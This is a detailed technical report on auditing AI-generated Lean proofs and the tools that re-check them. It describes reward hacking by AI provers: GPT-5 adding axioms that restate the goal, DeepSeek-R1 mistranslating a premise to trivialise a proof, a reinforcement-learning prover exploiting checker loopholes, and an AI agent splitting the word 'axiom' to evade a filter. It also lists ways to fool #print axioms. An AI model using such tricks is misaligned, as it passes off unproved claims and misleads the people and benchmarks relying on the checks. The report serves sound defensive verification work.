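| Was unfaithful in some other way | 2 |
| Was faithful to the problem | 2 |

More than half of the added axioms therefore simply stated the theorem to be proved, as in the "proof" of Goldbach's conjecture from an axiom stating it. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after other attempts had failed. It added an axiom at least once on 88 problems, and on 73 of these it did so in some runs but not others. On those 73, the runs with an added axiom took an average of 2.06 attempts in the second stage, compared with 1.31 for the other runs.

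DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed part, but it sometimes made the proof easier by mistranslating a premise in the first stage. In one problem, a premise states that someone won at a certain place, and the conclusion is that they won at the event held there. A proof needs a rule connecting the two, which the English text leaves out. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the event, after noting in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't prove the conclusion and added it as an axiom.

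Although Lean had accepted its file, GPT-5 then answered "uncertain" because it identified the added axiom as illegitimate. That answer would not have misled a reader, but a program that checked only whether the file compiled would have counted it as a proof.

### Shortcuts, misunderstandings and exploits

These cases show that the same Lean feature can appear in a proof for different reasons. LongCat-Flash-Prover, for example, has a legitimate use for `axiom`. To save space when the model works on a long proof, the surrounding software gives it the lemmas it has already proved in the form of axioms, without their proofs. The model's instructions allow it to cite these axioms but not to add its own. This is sound as long as the software has a proof of each lemma and puts it back in the final file.

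Adding an unstated but obvious fact, as GPT-5 did in 17 cases, is closer to a misunderstanding. People often reason this way, and problems written in English rarely include every assumption. But the task was to decide what follows from the given premises, so an added fact can make a wrong answer appear proved.

A model exploits the checker when its proof passes only because of a flaw in the check and training or search has favoured that proof for passing. The LongCat run is the clearest case. The model need not understand what it is doing. A model that often writes `apply?`, as people do, may by chance produce a combination that suppresses Lean's warning.

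Since a model's intention is hard to establish, it's more practical to test what the suspicious step contributes to the proof:

- If an ordinary proof can replace the step, as with GasStationManager's examples, the claim was true and the shortcut did no harm to the result.
- If removing the step makes the proof fail, as in Vamshi and Yang's audit, the proof depended on it.
- If the model can prove both a claim and its negation, it must have changed the assumptions, unless the problem itself is contradictory.
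- If the pass rate jumps during training and falls after someone repairs the check, the model was probably learning to exploit the flaw.

The first two tests are best used together. A legitimate use of `native_decide` also fails the second, because a proof with a missing step won't compile even if that step is true. In their audit, Vamshi and Yang avoided this problem by rejecting only proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, which has no legitimate use in a finished proof.

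### Why the results differ so much

The two studies differ most in what the models gained by passing the checker. In the LongCat run, a failed attempt earned nothing and a fake proof earned full reward, so training pushed the model toward fakes. Kim and colleagues didn't train the models they tested. "Uncertain" was often the correct answer in their tests, and even when they asked for a particular proof, the models could report failure. GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 might learn to cheat on the same problems if they were trained with Lean's acceptance as the only reward.

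Control over the file also matters, but it isn't enough to make models cheat. In the one-pass experiment, the models wrote every axiom themselves and mostly did so honestly. GPT-5 added far more illegitimate axioms when it had to work with a fixed translation, perhaps partly because it could no longer correct a translation that left out something the proof needed. It could add axioms only because it still wrote the complete file, and the researchers compared the two versions afterwards. A program that inserted the model's proof into a fixed file would have prevented most of these additions.

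The same problem would arise with program verifiers. If the reward depended only on whether Dafny or Verus reports success, a model could earn the reward by writing `assume false`, so the check also has to reject new assumptions and changes to the specification. Verus's `--no-cheating` option does part of this checking.

Much of the remaining difference comes from how the proofs were selected. Yang and colleagues saw proofs that developers had decided to publish, usually after checking them in some way, while the LongCat team looked at everything its model produced on 1,024 problems. Vamshi and Yang also examined every proof that compiled. Published proofs are the right sample for judging a published score, but they can't show how often a model produced fake proofs during training or how many fakes its developers filtered out.

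The benchmarks also differ in difficulty. Both provers in the audit of published proofs can solve most of miniF2F with real proofs. On PutnamBench, the small DeepSeek model found real proofs for only 9 of 659 problems, with 32 attempts at a complete proof per problem, so four fake proofs made up a large part of its apparent success.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude from the `apply?` case that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". The LongCat run supports this for loopholes that are easy to use, but it doesn't show that provers will exploit the mismatches between compiled code and its definition that worried Zwarich. None of the nine LongCat patterns involves `native_decide` or a compiler override, and the `native_decide` examples GasStationManager tested were harmless.

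But this is weak evidence that models can't or won't exploit such mismatches. When a model can earn full reward with one line that assumes `False`, it doesn't need to find an error in Lean's compiler. The repaired LongCat reward blocks that line, but native evaluation isn't among the nine patterns the team designed it to catch. A model trained against a check like this would have more to gain from a faulty library function, such as the version of `Array.foldl` that could be used to prove `False` until December 2025.

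## How does Lean list the axioms behind a theorem, and when is the list misleading?

The Lean command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a theorem. Vamshi and Yang found fake proofs by inspecting such lists, and Yang and colleagues used them to clear published proofs. But in the version of Lean that DeepSeek used, the command would have shown nothing wrong with a proof that hid a `sorry`. The command works by searching through everything a theorem refers to, and most of its failures happen when that search misses something.

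### The search

Lean stores every axiom, definition and theorem as a named constant with a type. A definition or theorem also has a value, which for a theorem is its proof term. Lean's documentation of an earlier version of the search shows that it keeps two collections, the names it has visited and the axioms it has found. Starting with the theorem's own name, it works as follows:

1. If it has already visited the name, it skips it.
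2. Otherwise it marks the name as visited and looks up the constant.
3. If the constant is an axiom, it adds the name to the axiom list.
4. It finds every name in the constant's type and value, and returns to step 1 with each of them.

This example uses the false axiom about subtraction again, but keeps it at a distance from the final theorem:

```lean
axiom sub_then_add (n : Nat) : n - 1 + 1 = n

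theorem pred_eq (n : Nat) : n = n - 1 + 1 := (sub_then_add n).symm
theorem has_pred (n : Nat) : ∃ m : Nat, n = m + 1 := ⟨n - 1, pred_eq n⟩
theorem zero_has_pred : ∃ m : Nat, 0 = m + 1 := has_pred 0

theorem result : (∃ m : Nat, 0 = m + 1) ∧ (True ∨ False) = True :=
  ⟨zero_has_pred, or_false True⟩
```

The proof of `result` mentions two theorems, `zero_has_pred` and the library's `or_false`. Leaving out names such as `Nat` and `Eq`, which lead to no axioms, the search follows these paths:

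```
result ── zero_has_pred ── has_pred ── pred_eq ── sub_then_add  (axiom)
      └── or_false ── propext  (axiom)
```

`#print axioms result` therefore lists both `propext` and `sub_then_add`, even though `sub_then_add` is three lemmas away from `result`. `Nat` occurs in almost every constant here, but the search examines it only once. This saves a lot of work in a large library, where thousands of theorems share the same foundations.

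Such chains are common in real projects. In *detecting sorry*, Buzzard (2018) described his definition of an affine scheme, a basic object in algebraic geometry. It relied on one definition that used a second, which used a third, which contained `sorry`. He had expected his editor to show him this.

The axiom list doesn't show how a theorem comes to depend on an axiom. The Batteries command `#print dependents` helps trace this. The user names the axioms to avoid, and the command lists each theorem in the file that depends on them, along with the theorems it directly references that are "to blame" for the dependence.

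### Why a text search is worse

A simpler audit would search the source text for words such as `axiom`, `sorry` and `native_decide`. It would reject good proofs, because a word can occur in a comment or in a lemma that the theorem doesn't use. It would also accept bad ones, since the axiom may be in an imported file or a tactic may have inserted it, as `apply?` did with `sorry` in DeepSeek's proofs.

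A user can also invoke native evaluation in several ways, by writing `native_decide` or `decide +native`, or by calling `Lean.reduceBool` without any tactic. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Rute cited a proof of `False` that used the direct call as a reminder that banning particular tactics with a text pattern is the wrong approach. When Rothgang (2025) proposed an automatic warning for Mathlib in *Linter for native_decide*, Damiano Testa asked whether it should look for the axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool` instead of the tactic, arguing that the axiom was the actual problem and the tactic only a way to introduce it.

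### Reading the entries

| Entry | What it means | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` | the proof uses ordinary Lean mathematics | usually nothing |
| `sorryAx` | this proof or one it depends on is unfinished | reject the proof |
| `Lean.trustCompiler`, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, `Lean.ofReduceNat` | the proof uses the old form of native evaluation | decide whether to trust the compiler and every override in the code that ran |
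| a name containing `_native.native_decide` or `_native.bv_decide` | going by the name, one native evaluation since Lean 4.29 | display the axiom's type with `#check` and decide whether to trust the computation |
| any other name | someone declared an axiom | read its type and decide whether it is true |

Lean doesn't shorten the list when one axiom makes another redundant. A user wondered whether Lean might list only `Lean.trustCompiler` when a proof uses both it and `Lean.ofReduceBool`. Yaël Dillies replied in the Zulip Chat Archive that the command for listing axioms reports every axiom used.

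The list describes a particular proof, and another proof of the same theorem may need fewer axioms. For example, a user complained in the Zulip Chat Archive that `omega`, a tactic for arithmetic, had brought `Classical.choice` into a proof that could easily do without it. Henrik Böving answered that Lean's core team doesn't consider this a problem.

A few projects cannot use the standard axioms as their allowlist. *Checking which axioms are used in a project* (Brasca, 2025) describes a formalisation of synthetic differential geometry, which is incompatible with classical logic. The project assumes one axiom of its own and must never use `Classical.choice`, so Brasca wanted to check every theorem in it. His allowlist would have to include the project's own axiom and leave out `Classical.choice`, which is a standard axiom.

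### Compiled results with no entry

On 10 October 2023, Carneiro posted a proof of `False` for which Lean reported no axioms. He had defined a truth value by drawing a random byte and testing whether it was at least 128. One theorem stated that the compiled code returned `false`, another that it returned `true`, and the kernel ran the code separately for each. Both theorems passed in about one run in four, so he could rerun the file until they did.

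The search found no axiom because the proof didn't use one. `Lean.reduceBool` was an ordinary opaque constant, and only the kernel's special rule connected it to the compiler. Within hours, Morrison proposed making `Lean.reduceBool` refer to a new axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, so that the search would find it. In the first draft, this axiom had the type `False`, which makes every statement provable. Carneiro reported that automated tools had already discovered this, and Morrison changed the type to `True`. The fix appeared in Lean 4.2.0-rc2. A second change blocked the route that had let the random byte into a supposedly pure function.

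The list could still omit the new marker, `Lean.trustCompiler`. An ordinary `native_decide` proof referred to the axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool`, whose type mentions `Lean.reduceBool`, whose definition mentions `Lean.trustCompiler`. The search did not follow the names in an axiom's type, so it could miss `Lean.trustCompiler`. The developers corrected this in September 2025, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.23.0* (2025). Until then, an audit that looked only for `Lean.trustCompiler` could have missed native evaluation, while one that permitted only the standard axioms would have rejected the proof for using `Lean.ofReduceBool`.

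### The unreported sorry

DeepSeek's hidden `sorry` went undetected for a different reason: Lean never stored the theorem, so there was no proof to search. As Rute noted in the Zulip Chat Archive, the faulty proof therefore also passed the re-checker lean4checker, after passing the editor's display and the normal build.

In *Checking axioms with leanchecker* (May 2025), Wieser asked for a re-checker that could forbid axioms beyond the standard ones. GasStationManager replied that SafeVerify, a tool based on lean4checker, already did this. But Thomas Zhu pointed out that SafeVerify used Lean's own function for finding axioms, which returned an empty list for the example of an unreported `sorry`.

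The DeepSeek bug can still affect benchmarks that run on Lean versions before 4.20.0. The axiom list can still reveal a hidden `sorry` in those versions, since Vamshi and Yang found theirs in Lean 4.15.0. Auditors can avoid mistaking an empty list for evidence of a proof by first confirming that the theorem exists in the stored output, with the expected statement.

Rute concluded more broadly in the Zulip Chat Archive that a serious checking tool shouldn't rely on `#print axioms` or its search function, because both are user-interface code that may have bugs and lacks the kernel's special status. The search itself depends on a compiler override, since Lean's documentation shows that the function for visiting the names in an expression uses `implemented_by` to run an `unsafe` replacement.

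### Proofs hidden inside modules

Lean's module system lets a file hide parts of its contents from the files that import it. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion, Snir Broshi noted that a definition or theorem from another module can appear to the importing file as an axiom, with a type but no value. A simple search for axioms would then report a proved theorem as an axiom and miss any real axiom in its hidden proof.

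For a time, `#print axioms` didn't work in modules. The Lean Language Reference for version 4.29 advised users to import the module into an ordinary file and run the command there. The developers restored the command in modules on 26 May 2026 (the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.30.0* (2026)). Lean now works out the axioms when it writes a compiled module to disk, while it still has all the proofs.

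This fixes the command for files that aren't written to deceive, but the reader of an imported theorem now relies partly on a record that the earlier build produced. A malicious program running during that build could presumably falsify the record.

AXLE, a service for checking and transforming Lean proofs, also had to adapt. It used to treat some module dependencies as disallowed axioms and so rejected valid submissions. Its developers fixed this in the release that added support for Lean 4.32.0.

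### Two gaps that remain

The axiom search follows names in types and values, which don't record the compiler's substitutions. In *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, Wieser (2025) declared an axiom asserting `False` and used it to prove a `csimp` rule that replaced 1 with 2. He then proved with `native_decide` that 1 equals 2. The axiom list for this theorem showed `Lean.ofReduceBool` but not the false axiom.

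Morrison suggested that `csimp` could refuse theorems that rest on nonstandard axioms. Wieser preferred a warning, so that people could still use rules they hadn't finished proving. The redesign in Lean 4.29 doesn't fix the problem. The new axiom would state the result of the computation, but its type still wouldn't mention the `csimp` rule, so the search wouldn't reach the false axiom.

The other gap is in how the list is displayed. Lean lets a file define new notation and commands and change how existing ones behave, so a submitted file can replace `#print axioms` with a command that always prints "does not depend on any axioms". An even simpler trick can fool a human reader. Lean allows Greek letters in names, so an author can declare an axiom called `prοpext`, with a Greek omicron, which looks almost exactly like the standard `propext`.

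A program that compares names exactly distinguishes the omicron from a Latin o. The auditor can avoid the replaced command only by reading the stored theorem with a program that the submitted file can't change. No release will remove this risk, because people also use the freedom to redefine commands to build the notation and tactics that make Lean practical.

### Allowlists after Lean 4.29

Before Lean 4.29, an auditor could permit native evaluation by adding `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler` to the allowlist. Each native evaluation now has its own axiom, so no fixed list of names can cover them all.

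An allowlist with only the three standard axioms needs no change, since it rejects all the new names. But a list of forbidden names that contains only the two old ones lets every new `native_decide` proof pass without anyone noticing. The warning that Testa suggested in 2025 would have this problem today.

An audit that permits native evaluation now has to recognise the axioms it adds by a naming pattern, which is easy to imitate. A metaprogram can add an axiom called `result._native.native_decide.ax_1` and give it the type `False`. Neither the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) nor Breitner's summary of RFC 12216 mentions a mark that only genuine results carry. Breitner's link from an axiom to the tactic that added it helps someone reading an honest file, but it isn't conclusive for a dishonest one, because the file's author may have redefined the tactic.

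The axiom's type is better evidence than its name. Lean's `nativeEqTrue` always asserts that some expression without free variables equals `true`, so an auditor can reject an axiom of any other form. This check excludes the axiom of type `False`, but an author can still assert that `decide p` equals `true` for a false `p`. The auditor therefore has to recompile and rerun the expression in a process that the author doesn't control.

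If that run returns `true`, it doesn't matter who added the axiom, because the auditor has the same evidence that running the tactic would have given. The result still depends on any compiler overrides in the author's file, which the auditor has to review or forbid. The test would fail immediately for Goldbach's conjecture, because nobody has a program to run.

An audit should also be able to use the axioms' types to permit `bv_decide` without permitting `native_decide` in general, by accepting only axioms about `bv_decide`'s checking function.

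### Why Mathlib's daily check permitted trustCompiler

Mathlib's maintainers run a daily check with nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust. In January 2026, the check allowed the three standard axioms and `Lean.trustCompiler`. In *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, Hanson (2026) asked about the last of these, since Mathlib isn't supposed to depend on compiled results.

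Chris Bailey answered that Lean's core library defines `Lean.reduceBool` and `Lean.reduceNat`, and that both definitions refer to the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`. Mathlib imports these definitions even though its theorems don't need them. They are opaque, but nanoda still has to check their definitions, which requires the axiom.

Permitting `Lean.trustCompiler` does little harm in nanoda. As Robin Arnez pointed out, nanoda can't run Lean's compiled code, so for nanoda the axiom only asserts that `True` is true. The list of permitted axioms also left out `Lean.ofReduceBool`, so an ordinary `native_decide` proof would have failed the check. Such a proof from Lean 4.29 or later would also fail, because its new axiom isn't on the list.

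The same allowlist would be unsafe for an audit that relies on Lean's official kernel. Arnez proved the statement of `Lean.ofReduceBool` as a theorem that depends only on `Lean.trustCompiler`, so an author could use this theorem in place of the forbidden axiom and pass the audit. His proof has the kernel run two small compiled programs, one returning `true` and the other `false`. Nanoda can't run these compiled programs, so it should reject the proof.

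### Pinned lists

A project can also turn its axiom lists into tests. The command `#guard_msgs` compares the output of another command with a text stored above it:

```lean
/-- info: 'result' depends on axioms: [propext, sub_then_add] -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms result
```

If a later change adds or removes an axiom, the output no longer matches the recorded list and the build fails. The Lean Language Reference recommends this check because updates to external libraries can silently add an axiom dependency. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, which studies players who commit to cooperating, uses this check for all 56 of its declarations. None of the lists contains `sorryAx` or a user-declared axiom.

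Since Lean 4.29, renaming a theorem that uses native evaluation also renames the axioms that native evaluation adds, so a test that pins the axiom list can fail after a harmless edit. More seriously, `#print axioms` prints only names, so the pinned list would still match if someone changed the type of `sub_then_add` to another claim, or to `False`. Pinning the output of `#check sub_then_add` as well would catch this.

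Even an axiom's full type doesn't show that the axiom is true. `sub_then_add` was false from the start, yet Lean printed its name in the same way as that of `propext`. The search can establish that `result` uses `sub_then_add`, but somebody has to try n = 0 to discover that the axiom is false. A short list doesn't prove soundness either. A proof could exploit the kernel bugs that the developers fixed in Lean 4.33.0 without using any axiom, so its list could have been empty.

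## How are proofs from an untrusted model re-checked?

The Lean Language Reference recommends stricter checks for malicious proofs than for honest ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. An honest proof may contain mistakes, but it has no code that clearly serves only to bypass Lean's checks, such as the option `debug.skipKernelTC`, which turns off the kernel's check. Malicious code may also exploit bugs or compromise the computer.

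This classification doesn't depend on whether a model intends to deceive anyone. The hidden `sorry` in DeepSeek's proofs came from an ordinary tactic, although, according to Rute, people used to believe that Lean would skip the kernel only if somebody had written metaprogramming code to make it do so. Rute worried that the next such bug might involve a more powerful tactic, such as `grind`. A reader would then struggle to tell a fake proof from a proof that was short because of good automation. It is therefore reasonable to check every unreviewed proof from a model as if it were hostile.

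### Why printing axioms in the submitted file isn't enough

In February 2026, a user described a new benchmark in the Zulip Chat Archive. The benchmark accepted a proof if the file compiled without warnings, contained none of 19 banned words such as `sorry` and `native_decide`, and passed a check with `#print axioms`. Johan Commelin replied that Comparator, a separate program, was the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs.

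A check that searches a proof file for banned words is easy to evade. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a submission to FormalQualBench, a benchmark from the company Math Inc., in which an AI coding agent joined the strings "ax" and "iom" and made Lean run the result as a command. The file therefore declared an axiom without containing the word "axiom".

`#print axioms` would normally list that axiom, but a submitted file has several ways around the command too:

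- It can replace the command with one that always reports no axioms.
- It can add a false theorem to Lean's environment (the collection of everything Lean has accepted so far) without sending it to the kernel. One test case calls an internal function with the kernel check turned off and adds a declaration `false` of type `False`. The declaration isn't an axiom, so the axiom list doesn't show it.
- It can change what the theorem means. In an example by Xin and colleagues, the file defines its own `sqrt`, which returns its argument unchanged, and proves `sqrt 4 = 4`. The proof is valid, but the theorem isn't about square roots.
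- It can attack the computer. Niels Voss pointed out in the discussion that Rute started that Lean metaprograms can run any code, so a file could in theory alter the Lean installation to make it accept certain proofs.

An auditor therefore needs a program that the submitted file can't change and a statement that the submitter didn't write.

### Replaying stored proofs: lean4checker and nanoda

When Lean builds a project, it stores the finished declarations in `.olean` files. The re-checker lean4checker reads these files and replays the declarations, meaning that it sends them through the kernel again. It rejects the false theorem above because the kernel now checks its proof. With the option `--fresh`, it also replays the imports. Users can save time by omitting this option and checking only some modules while trusting others, such as Mathlib. Lean 4.28 incorporated the tool under the name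 leanchecker.

Replaying also catches accidental bugs in how Lean tracks proofs that it checks in parallel. But lean4checker doesn't take the expected theorem as input, so it didn't detect that DeepSeek's theorem was missing. As Carneiro put it, checking whether a file is well formed isn't enough, because the file could be empty. lean4checker also accepts user-declared axioms, since the kernel does.

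The lean4checker tool also doesn't validate the format of the `.olean` files. The Lean Language Reference warns that an attacker could craft a file with invalid pointers or invalid text data. It recommends running the tool routinely to deter simple attacks, but not relying on it to stop a determined attacker.

The independent checker nanoda reads proofs another program has exported from the `.olean` files and checks them with its own kernel. A false proof then has to get past both kernels, as Kumar's did in the summer of 2026. nanoda can also restrict axioms to an allowlist, as it does in Mathlib's daily check. But on its own, it doesn't compare a theorem with the statement someone wanted proved.

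### Comparing two files: SafeVerify

GasStationManager adapted lean4checker's code to write SafeVerify, which compares a submitted proof with the statement it is meant to prove. It takes two `.olean` files, a target containing the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, and a submission that should contain the proof. According to its documentation, SafeVerify first replays both files. For each declaration in the target, it then looks for one in the submission with the same name, kind and type. A definition must also have the same body, unless the target's version depends on `sorry`. Finally, SafeVerify checks which axioms the submission's theorems and definitions depend on and rejects any beyond the standard three.

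This comparison catches a theorem that Lean never stored. GasStationManager maintains a version of SafeVerify for Lean 4.9.0 so that people can check DeepSeek's published proofs. Thomas Zhu had criticised the tool for relying on Lean's own axiom search, but later accepted that this didn't invalidate it, because SafeVerify runs the search after replaying the file. Carneiro also considered the search correct as long as the kernel had built the environment.

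But Carneiro also found that SafeVerify trusts the files a submission imports, so someone who submits several files could hide an unchecked theorem in one that the main file imports. GasStationManager replied that the website using SafeVerify accepted only single files and ran them in a fixed Lean installation, so submitters couldn't import files of their own.

SafeVerify doesn't protect the computer while Lean compiles the submission, so its documentation suggests compiling it in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do. It also suggests that anyone who intends to run the submitted program search the source text for `implemented_by` and `extern`, which are hard to detect in an `.olean` file.

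### An extra axiom in Comparator

The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, wrote Comparator for the AIMO competitions, in which language models solve mathematics problems. The organiser writes a challenge file, which contains the statement to be proved, and a configuration file, which lists the theorems to check and the permitted axioms.

Suppose the challenge file defines `Goldbach` as before and asks for a proof:

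```lean
theorem goldbach : Goldbach := sorry
```

A model submits a file with the same definition and the earlier "proof", which assumes the conjecture as the axiom `key_lemma` and then cites it.

The documentation of *Comparator* describes six steps, which would treat this submission as follows:

1. Comparator builds the challenge file in a sandbox. The build can read the whole file system but can write only to the project's build directory and the system's device files.
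2. It exports the resulting declarations, using a sandbox that can't write to the build directory either.
3. It builds and exports the submission in the same way. The build succeeds because Lean accepts the axiom.
4. It compares the declarations used in the theorem's statement with those in the challenge. `Goldbach` has the same definition in both, so the submission passes. A false `sqrt` or a changed plus sign would fail here.
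5. It looks for the axioms behind the submitted proof, finds `key_lemma`, and rejects the submission because `key_lemma` isn't on the permitted list.
6. If the submission had passed, Comparator would replay it through Lean's kernel and, if the organiser had enabled nanoda, check it there too.

Step 6 alone would not have caught the cheat, because `goldbach` does follow from `key_lemma`. Comparator avoids loading the `.olean` files into the comparing program, since a sophisticated adversary could use them to attack it.

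These guarantees hold only if the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy, and the organiser has not already compiled the submission outside the sandbox, which could have altered the challenge file. The sandbox must also be secure. Its current version has a known vulnerability, which the documentation says Linux 7.1 will fix, and until then users run a longer command that guards against it. With nanoda enabled, only one of the two kernels has to be correct.

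Comparator also depends on matching software versions. In a January 2026 post in the Zulip Chat Archive, James Hanson reported a run that stopped after building the challenge file because the export program couldn't read the file's "incompatible header". Such a failure doesn't show whether the proof is valid.

A challenge file can also leave a definition open, so that the solver has to supply an answer as well as a proof. This creates an opportunity to cheat without an axiom. The example in the documentation asks whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, is true:

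```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The organiser wants the answer `True` or `False`, but a solver can define `ChallengeSolution` as `RiemannHypothesis` and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires a further check of every such answer, possibly by a person.

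### A faster check without replay

AXLE's `verify_proof` also compares a submission with a separate file containing the statement. It rejects `sorry`, changed types, declarations marked `unsafe` and axioms other than Lean's three standard ones. Because it examines what Lean produces from the source, it can find an axiom that is disguised in the text. Xin and colleagues test it on a file that introduces a command called `totally_safe_decl`, which expands to an axiom declaration. The file uses this command to assume `False`, then derives 1 = 2 with a custom tactic called `fake_simp`. `verify_proof` rejects the theorem and names the axiom.

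To save time, `verify_proof` doesn't replay the environment. It treats every declaration as already checked by the kernel, so it accepts the unchecked theorem `false : False` that lean4checker rejects. Xin and colleagues chose this design because they built the service for cooperative clients. Axiom Math's documentation, *verify_proof*, recommends using a stricter tool in addition when code is untrusted.

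The tools treat the main threats as follows:

| Tool | User-declared axioms | Native evaluation since Lean 4.29 | Unchecked declarations | Changed statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lean4checker | accepts | accepts the result as an axiom | rejects | makes no comparison |
| nanoda | rejects unless permitted | rejects unless its axiom is permitted | rejects | makes no comparison |
| SafeVerify | rejects | rejects | rejects in the submitted file, but trusts imports | rejects |
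| Comparator | rejects unless permitted | rejects unless its axiom is permitted | rejects | rejects |
| `verify_proof` | rejects by default | rejects by default | accepts | rejects |

### What re-checkers can do with native evaluation

Before Lean 4.29, a re-checker couldn't confirm a `native_decide` proof because it didn't have the compiled program that the kernel had to run. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, posted an example from a 1990 Putnam problem that asks how many pairs of subsets of {1, ..., 10} meet a certain condition. A model had used `native_decide` to try all of the roughly one million pairs. When SafeVerify replayed the proof, the kernel couldn't find the program `putnam_1990_a6._nativeDecide_1_1` and stopped with the error "unknown declaration".

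This rejection is not evidence that the theorem is false. SafeVerify would have rejected the proof in any case, because the proof depended on the axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool`.

Lean now records the program's result as an axiom, so a re-checker can check every other step of the proof. The re-checker still can't confirm that the program returned `true`, or that it should have. SafeVerify, Comparator and `verify_proof` therefore still reject the proof under the usual allowlist, but they now do so because of an axiom that an auditor can read.

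Axiom Math lets users permit these axioms with a name pattern, such as every name that starts with the theorem's name followed by `_native.native_decide`. It advises against this for untrusted code because such names are easy to imitate. A narrower option permits only the axioms that `bv_decide` generates. Users can also try to remove the native step, either with AXLE's repair tool, which attempts to replace `native_decide`, or with a separate program that SafeVerify's documentation suggests.

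### Checking inside a training reward

A training run may need to check thousands of proofs at each step, so speed matters. In Rute's discussion, Chris Bailey argued that replaying a full environment is suitable for checking a paper or a high-profile result, but not for a training loop. GasStationManager, however, warned that a model in training will find the flaws in a weaker checker.

Xin and colleagues timed each tool on 1,000 requests that AXLE had received in production. They used the same machine for every tool, ran four requests at a time, and limited each request to ten minutes. The last column below is calculated from the average rates they report.

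| Tool | Median time per request | Requests with a verdict | Time for 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 seconds | 100% | 39 minutes |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 seconds | 99.9% | 2.6 hours |
| Comparator | 95.7 seconds | 93.8% | 10.7 hours |

`verify_proof` gave the same verdict as Comparator on all 938 requests where Comparator reached one, rejecting 880 and accepting 58. No submission in this sample passed the faster `verify_proof` check by exploiting its lack of replay, and the team reports never having seen this in production.

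That is reassuring about AXLE's existing users, but it doesn't show what a model would learn if `verify_proof` determined its reward. The known exploit needs only a little metaprogramming. The FormalQualBench submission shows that an AI agent can already use metaprogramming to add an axiom, and adding an unchecked theorem isn't much harder.

One solution is to run `verify_proof` on every attempt and Comparator only on those that pass. In this sample, Comparator would re-check about 58 proofs. At its average rate, this would take about 37 minutes instead of nearly 11 hours, provided that valid proofs don't take much longer than rejected ones. This saves less time as the model improves, because more attempts pass.

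Rute proposed a similar arrangement in 2025, with fast checks first and a full replay every night or week. He noted that any disagreement between the two would reveal either a bug or an exploit. Developers could then correct the reward before the exploit spreads through training.

Strict tools also reject some valid proofs. SafeVerify disagreed with `verify_proof` on 7 of 999 requests, and all seven rejections were mistakes. Each file had private helper declarations inside a namespace, which is a way of grouping names. Lean adds the module's name to a private declaration's internal name, so the same declaration gets different internal names in the target and the submission. SafeVerify therefore reported the target's private declarations as missing, even though the main theorem was identical.

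Of the 999 requests, `verify_proof` accepted 58, and SafeVerify wrongly rejected seven of those, or about 12%. In training, these errors would withhold reward from valid proofs and might teach a model to avoid private helpers. Rewarding a false proof would be a much bigger problem, and Rute was willing to accept a few wrong rejections as long as no false proof passed.

Comparator can presumably make mistakes of this kind too. In the discussion that Patel started, Rute warned that all such tools can be too strict about tiny differences. Eric Wieser added that even identical text can produce different internal results in two files, because Lean may reuse a helper declaration it created earlier under another name.

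### Checking benchmark scores

The computation needed for re-checking matters less when scoring a benchmark, because the scorer checks at most a few final proofs per problem. Patel gave the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.5, 50 problems from each of six datasets. The agent produced files that compiled without `sorry` for 139 of the 300 problems, but SafeVerify, a stricter check, accepted only 118 of them. On miniF2F, the score fell from 45 problems to 34.

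Most failures across Patel's runs came from `native_decide`. Some uses were trivial, such as proving that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2, while the Putnam proof used it for the whole problem. Patel also reports that another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, occasionally added axioms despite instructions not to. The difference between the two scores includes several kinds of failure, so it doesn't measure cheating.

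The benchmark *lean eval* limits what a solver can change. The solver writes the proof in `Submission.lean` and can add helper files. The statement is in a separate challenge file, and a fixed file, `Solution.lean`, specifies which submitted theorem Comparator should check. The solver isn't supposed to edit these two files or the configuration. The benchmark then runs both Comparator and nanoda. Solvers may import certain additional libraries, but the problem statements may not, so these libraries can't change what a problem means.

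PutnamBench's official leaderboard has used SafeVerify for some submissions. Re-checking older proofs requires a tool that works with the version of Lean they were written in, so GasStationManager has made versions of SafeVerify for published proofs by Kimina-Prover, Seed-Prover and Trinity, in addition to the one for DeepSeek.

### Checking a large project before publication

In September 2025, Math Inc.'s AI agent Gauss produced a large formal proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) discusses how to verify such a proof. The common answer was to check that it compiles, that `#print axioms` lists only the standard axioms, and that lean4checker accepts it. Rute objected that these checks could still miss exploits and changes to the theorem's statement.

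SafeVerify would cover more, but it trusted imports, and Gauss's project had many files. Rute suggested combining the tools:

1. Trace the main theorem and all the definitions that its statement uses.
2. Put them in a template project, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.
3. Have a person inspect the template.
4. Run lean4checker on the whole project.
5. Run SafeVerify or a similar tool to compare each template file with the final version.

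The people inspecting the template don't have to read every lemma. For Gauss's theorem, they would have found only one definition that wasn't already in Mathlib.

Carneiro explained that the replay can proceed one file at a time. Each check confirms that a file is correct if its imports are, so checking all the imports as well covers the whole project. But he had warned earlier that a file can contain code that Lean runs while setting up the environment for any file that imports it. The auditor has to prevent untrusted code from running at this stage.

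Comparator, which Lean's developers released later that year, handles projects with several files. *Updates* (GasStationManager, 2026) offers a template that keeps the theorem statements in a separate directory and uses both SafeVerify and Comparator to check the proofs against them. The checks can run automatically on GitHub whenever someone changes the project.

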